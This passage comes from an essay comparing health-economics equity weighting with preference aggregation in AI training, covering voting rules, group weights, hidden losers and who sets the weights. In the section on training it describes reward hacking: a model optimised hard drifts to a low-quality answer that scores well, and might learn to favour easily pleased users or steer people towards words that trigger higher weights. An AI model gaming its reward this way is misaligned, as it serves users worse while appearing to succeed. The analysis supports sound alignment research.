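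But the choice of convention decides the result. The brief answer scores higher on the first scale in the table, the detailed one scores higher on the second, and the two tie when scored from 0 to 1. Using money as the unit would bias the result towards richer people. If utility follows the logarithm of income, someone earning £60,000 will pay about three times as much for the same benefit as someone earning £20,000. Developers could settle on a unit, as health economists did, but nobody can interpret their weights until they state which unit they use.

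### Voting instead of adding

A designer could avoid the problem by never adding utilities. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose training language models to imitate a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which needs only the share of people who prefer one answer to the other in each pair. A lottery here is a set of probabilities of giving each answer. It is maximal if, when people vote between an answer drawn from it and one drawn from any other lottery, its answer gets at least half the votes on average.

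Suppose five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each other colour by three votes to two, so the maximal lottery always chooses blue. RLHF favours red, because in ideal conditions it ranks answers by how many of their comparisons they win, and red wins 7 out of 10 while blue wins 6. If there are instead three people whose rankings make each colour beat one rival and lose to the other, the lottery gives each colour a one-third chance.

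This approach doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose the two people who prefer red would gain 10 units from it and nothing from blue, while the other three would gain 10 from blue and 9 from red. Red would produce 47 units in total and blue 30, but the maximal lottery would choose blue. In the earlier 70–30 example, it would choose A every time, so the people with the strongest preferences would never get the answer they wanted.

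Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a method can lose by relying on comparisons. The loss depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At a β of 10, people pick the better of two answers 73% of the time when it is better for them by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average utility at that β. Maximal lotteries come close to that limit. RLHF's worst case is at least roughly twice as bad, and it can be exponentially worse when the developer limits how far training can move the model.

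If a developer has only comparisons, maximal lotteries are the safest choice for average utility. But the proof assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the argument that the method serves people well depends on a common scale, even though the method itself can be used without one.

Voting does have an advantage when people know how the developer will use their answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences under rules that settle each question by counting the people on each side. If the developer also counted how strongly people feel, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

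A designer can also give some people's votes extra weight. If 100 people split 70 to 30, counting each minority vote 2.5 times turns 30 votes into 75 and reverses the result. This is not an equity weight in the health economist's sense, because the designer can't tell from votes how well off the minority is or when the extra weight should end.

### A score that training searches

A health committee uses an equity-weighted result once, to assess a programme that somebody else designed. AI training repeatedly adjusts a system towards whatever scores highest, so it can produce behaviour that exploits errors in the score as well as the behaviour the designer wanted.

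*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three answers whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The original model gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2%. The reward puts 60% of its weight on quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature. The table assumes that only the third answer has that feature, and shows what happens as the developer weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

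| Training | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward is a reasonable guide at first because the worst answer is rare. Strong training makes that answer common, so quality falls while the reward keeps rising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

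Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far training can safely move a model from its original version. They used a large reward model in place of people to compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on the results. They found that the safe distance grew only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

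Their study did not look at separate groups, but it suggests a problem for anyone who trains a reward model for each one. If the majority supplies 300,000 comparisons and a minority supplies 3,000, training on the minority's reward can safely move the model only about 63% as far, other things being equal. An amount of training that suits the majority's reward could then go past the point where the minority's is reliable. However, because the relationship is logarithmic, having a hundredth of the data reduces the safe distance by little more than a third.

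A mistaken equity weight would create errors of its own. Suppose the right weight for a group is 1.5 and the developer sets it at 2.5. A change that gives the group 1 point and lowers everyone else's total by 2 points would raise the score by 0.5, but reduce the correctly weighted total by 0.5. A health committee using the wrong weight would make this mistake only when a programme happened to offer such an exchange, whereas training would push the model towards these exchanges in every kind of conversation.

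Mistaken group labels are another weakness. Suppose a developer guesses from people's writing that 100 users are disadvantaged and gives them a weight of 3, but 30 of them are not. If those 30 are easier to please, the model can get the extra reward during training by serving them and neglecting the other 70. If the label depends on the conversation itself, a chatbot might learn to steer people towards words that trigger the higher weight. These are predictions based on how over-optimisation works, and nobody has documented either failure.

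Health agencies face a slower version of the same search, since drug companies decide when to submit an analysis of inequality. Developers can also correct a reward as they go. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which used simulated judgements, repeatedly retraining the reward model reduced overoptimisation, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. The difference between the two fields is therefore one of speed and scale, but it is large. A committee member can question a suspicious result before the health service spends any money, whereas a model may exploit an error thousands of times during training before anyone looks.

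### Who loses?

When the NHS considers a new drug, analysts subtract the health that other patients would lose if the money went to the drug. A reward function normally scores the system's behaviour and leaves out what the developer could have achieved for other people with the same labels, computing power or staff time. It may also leave out people who never use the system, such as job applicants whom a recruiter's chatbot helps to reject.

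Suppose a chatbot has 900,000 users in one group and 100,000 in another, and each asks one question. The developer moves some of the labelling budget from the larger group to the smaller one. The smaller group's share of good answers rises by 4 percentage points, which is 4,000 more good answers. The larger group's share falls by only half a point, but that is 4,500 fewer good answers. A developer who reported only the 4-point improvement would hide this loss. The change is worthwhile if a good answer for the smaller group counts at least 1.125 times as much as one for the larger group.

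*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) warns about hidden losses of this kind when developers give some groups' data more weight in training. A parity measure can improve because the model now underestimates how common an outcome is in one group. The paper recommends publishing each group's error rates alongside the parity measure.

Wojtowicz and colleagues do model the people who lose out. They compare each person's welfare with what it would be under a system that chooses between answers at random, then find the model that maximises total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. The floor acts like an equity weight that applies only to people who would otherwise fall below it. In their chatbot data, raising the floor reduced average welfare, and the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

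Random choice is a low baseline, though. A user could do slightly better than that and still be much worse off than with the previous version of the chatbot, and that loss is more like the one a patient suffers when their clinic closes.

Software can often help one person without making another worse off, which is the best reason not to worry. Only one patient can receive a particular liver, but giving one user a good answer doesn't prevent another from getting one. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate an individual's reward from a handful of choices by modeling it as a mixture of a few common components. If each user had their own reward, Ana could have brief answers and Ben detailed ones.

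Personalisation works for matters of style, but not when a system allocates loans, jobs or kidneys, because a decision in one person's favour can disadvantage someone else. Halpern and colleagues also mention the risk that personalised answers, even when users want them, may narrow the information those users see and reinforce their existing views.

Health economists, like AI developers, lack good data on who loses out, but NICE publishes its assumption about who those people are and requires companies to test alternative assumptions. If an AI developer has never listed who loses out, outsiders have no such assumption to test.

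### Who belongs to the group?

An economist can carry out a distributional analysis using statistics for whole areas, without knowing any patient's social group. A group-weighted reward, however, requires a group label for each person whose outcome or opinion it counts, and chatbot developers often don't have these labels. Gölz and colleagues see no hope of sorting users into groups, or of estimating a reward for each group, when users are anonymous and may each provide only one comparison.

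Many of the groups studied in AI research also have little to do with disadvantage. The experiments on pooled and maximin rewards mostly divided people by taste. Someone who prefers short answers may deserve a chatbot that serves them better, but they don't have a claim to extra weight comparable to that of men in the most deprived parts of England.

Social categories are difficult to use in practice. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) trains a reward model with limits on the differences between demographic groups, which involves comparing every pair of groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands produce 40 combined groups and 780 pairs. Some of those groups will contain very few people, and some people won't accept the category a developer puts them in.

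Even accurate group labels can mislead if the records of people's needs are wrong. *Reweighting is not Harmless* uses the example of postpartum depression, for which members of racial and ethnic minority groups are less likely to be screened. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 new mothers in each of two groups have the condition, but doctors record 120 cases in one group and 75 in the other. A model that predicts 120 cases in each group seems to overestimate the second group's risk, but it underestimates it. Correcting the apparent error would make the model worse for the group whose cases doctors miss more often.

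The law may also restrict what developers can do. Round and Paulden warned that some equity weights could break anti-discrimination law, and the risk seems more direct when a system makes decisions about individuals. A lender could use ethnicity only during training, to check and rebalance errors, and then give the same score to applicants who differ only in ethnicity. Or it could use ethnicity when it decides each application. *Reweighting is not Harmless* suggests a method of the second kind, which sets a different decision threshold for each group so that the model misses the same share of cases in each. Two people with the same score could then get different decisions because of their group. Whether either use is lawful depends on the country, the characteristic and the type of decision, so a developer who is allowed to measure a gap can't assume it is also allowed to correct it this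 way.

A designer who weights people by how badly the system serves them may not need group labels. Atkinson's function weights people this way, and the floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues use also apply to individuals. Doing without group labels avoids disputes about categories and probably much of the legal risk.

Giving more weight to worse-off individuals, without regard to group, requires a comparable measure of how well off each person is, which pairwise choices don't provide. It also treats all low scores alike. A chatbot may serve one user badly because its training data contains little of her dialect, and another because he wants every answer in rhyme. Most people would consider only the first unfair, and a designer who ignores groups will find it hard to tell the two apart.

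### Who may set the weights?

NICE is a public body that publishes its rules, consults on them and replies to objections. An AI company can choose its weights without doing any of this. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and floors in their method "concentrate power in whoever sets them", but they leave open who should set them. They add that ordinary RLHF also sets weights, but less openly.

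Wong (2020), in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, treats the choice of a fairness standard as a political question that technical work alone can't settle. Wong proposes settling it through deliberation, using Daniels and Sabin's "accountability for reasonableness". A company that gave one group's errors twice the weight of another's would then have to give the people affected its reasons and a way to appeal.

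Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, reach a similar position from a different starting point. They argue that developers should align AI with principles that come out of fair processes. They object that many accounts of alignment, which say that an AI system should follow people's intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless, don't take seriously the need to justify how the system operates. On this view, a company that had somehow found the public's true aversion to inequality would still owe people a justification for using it.

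In a separate essay, Gabriel argues that egalitarian norms of justice apply to some uses of AI. Those systems must support citizens' rights and meet a standard of public justification, and their developers must pay particular attention to the worst off. Meeting these requirements takes more than a fair procedure, because a company could consult widely and still adopt weights that left the worst off with very little.

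Private ownership doesn't rule any of this out, since many of the insurers that Daniels and Sabin had in mind were private companies. Public bodies can also be opaque. NICE's sickle cell committee, for example, never published the limit it would have set if it hadn't been concerned about inequality. And dissatisfied users can leave a chatbot for a competitor, while patients in England can't easily leave the NHS.

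These are good reasons not to assume that only public weights are legitimate. But being able to leave helps only people who chose the system. A loan applicant doesn't choose the lender's software, and a company that fears losing customers has the most reason to listen to those who pay the most.

Appeals are also harder to arrange for AI. A patient group can challenge NICE's decision about a particular drug. A chatbot user who gets worse answers because of a developer's equity weights sees only the answers. The user has no decision to appeal against and no easy way to find out what other people received. If the user won an appeal, the company might have to retrain the model, which would change its behaviour towards everyone else.

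Heinrichs, a philosopher, draws on research into algorithmic fairness to argue that accountability for reasonableness needs amending for AI in health care. That research gives some grounds for the view. Accountability for reasonableness assumes that an organisation knows the reasons for its decisions and can publish them. A developer can publish the weights in a reward function, but training may produce a policy that treats people in ways those weights don't explain.
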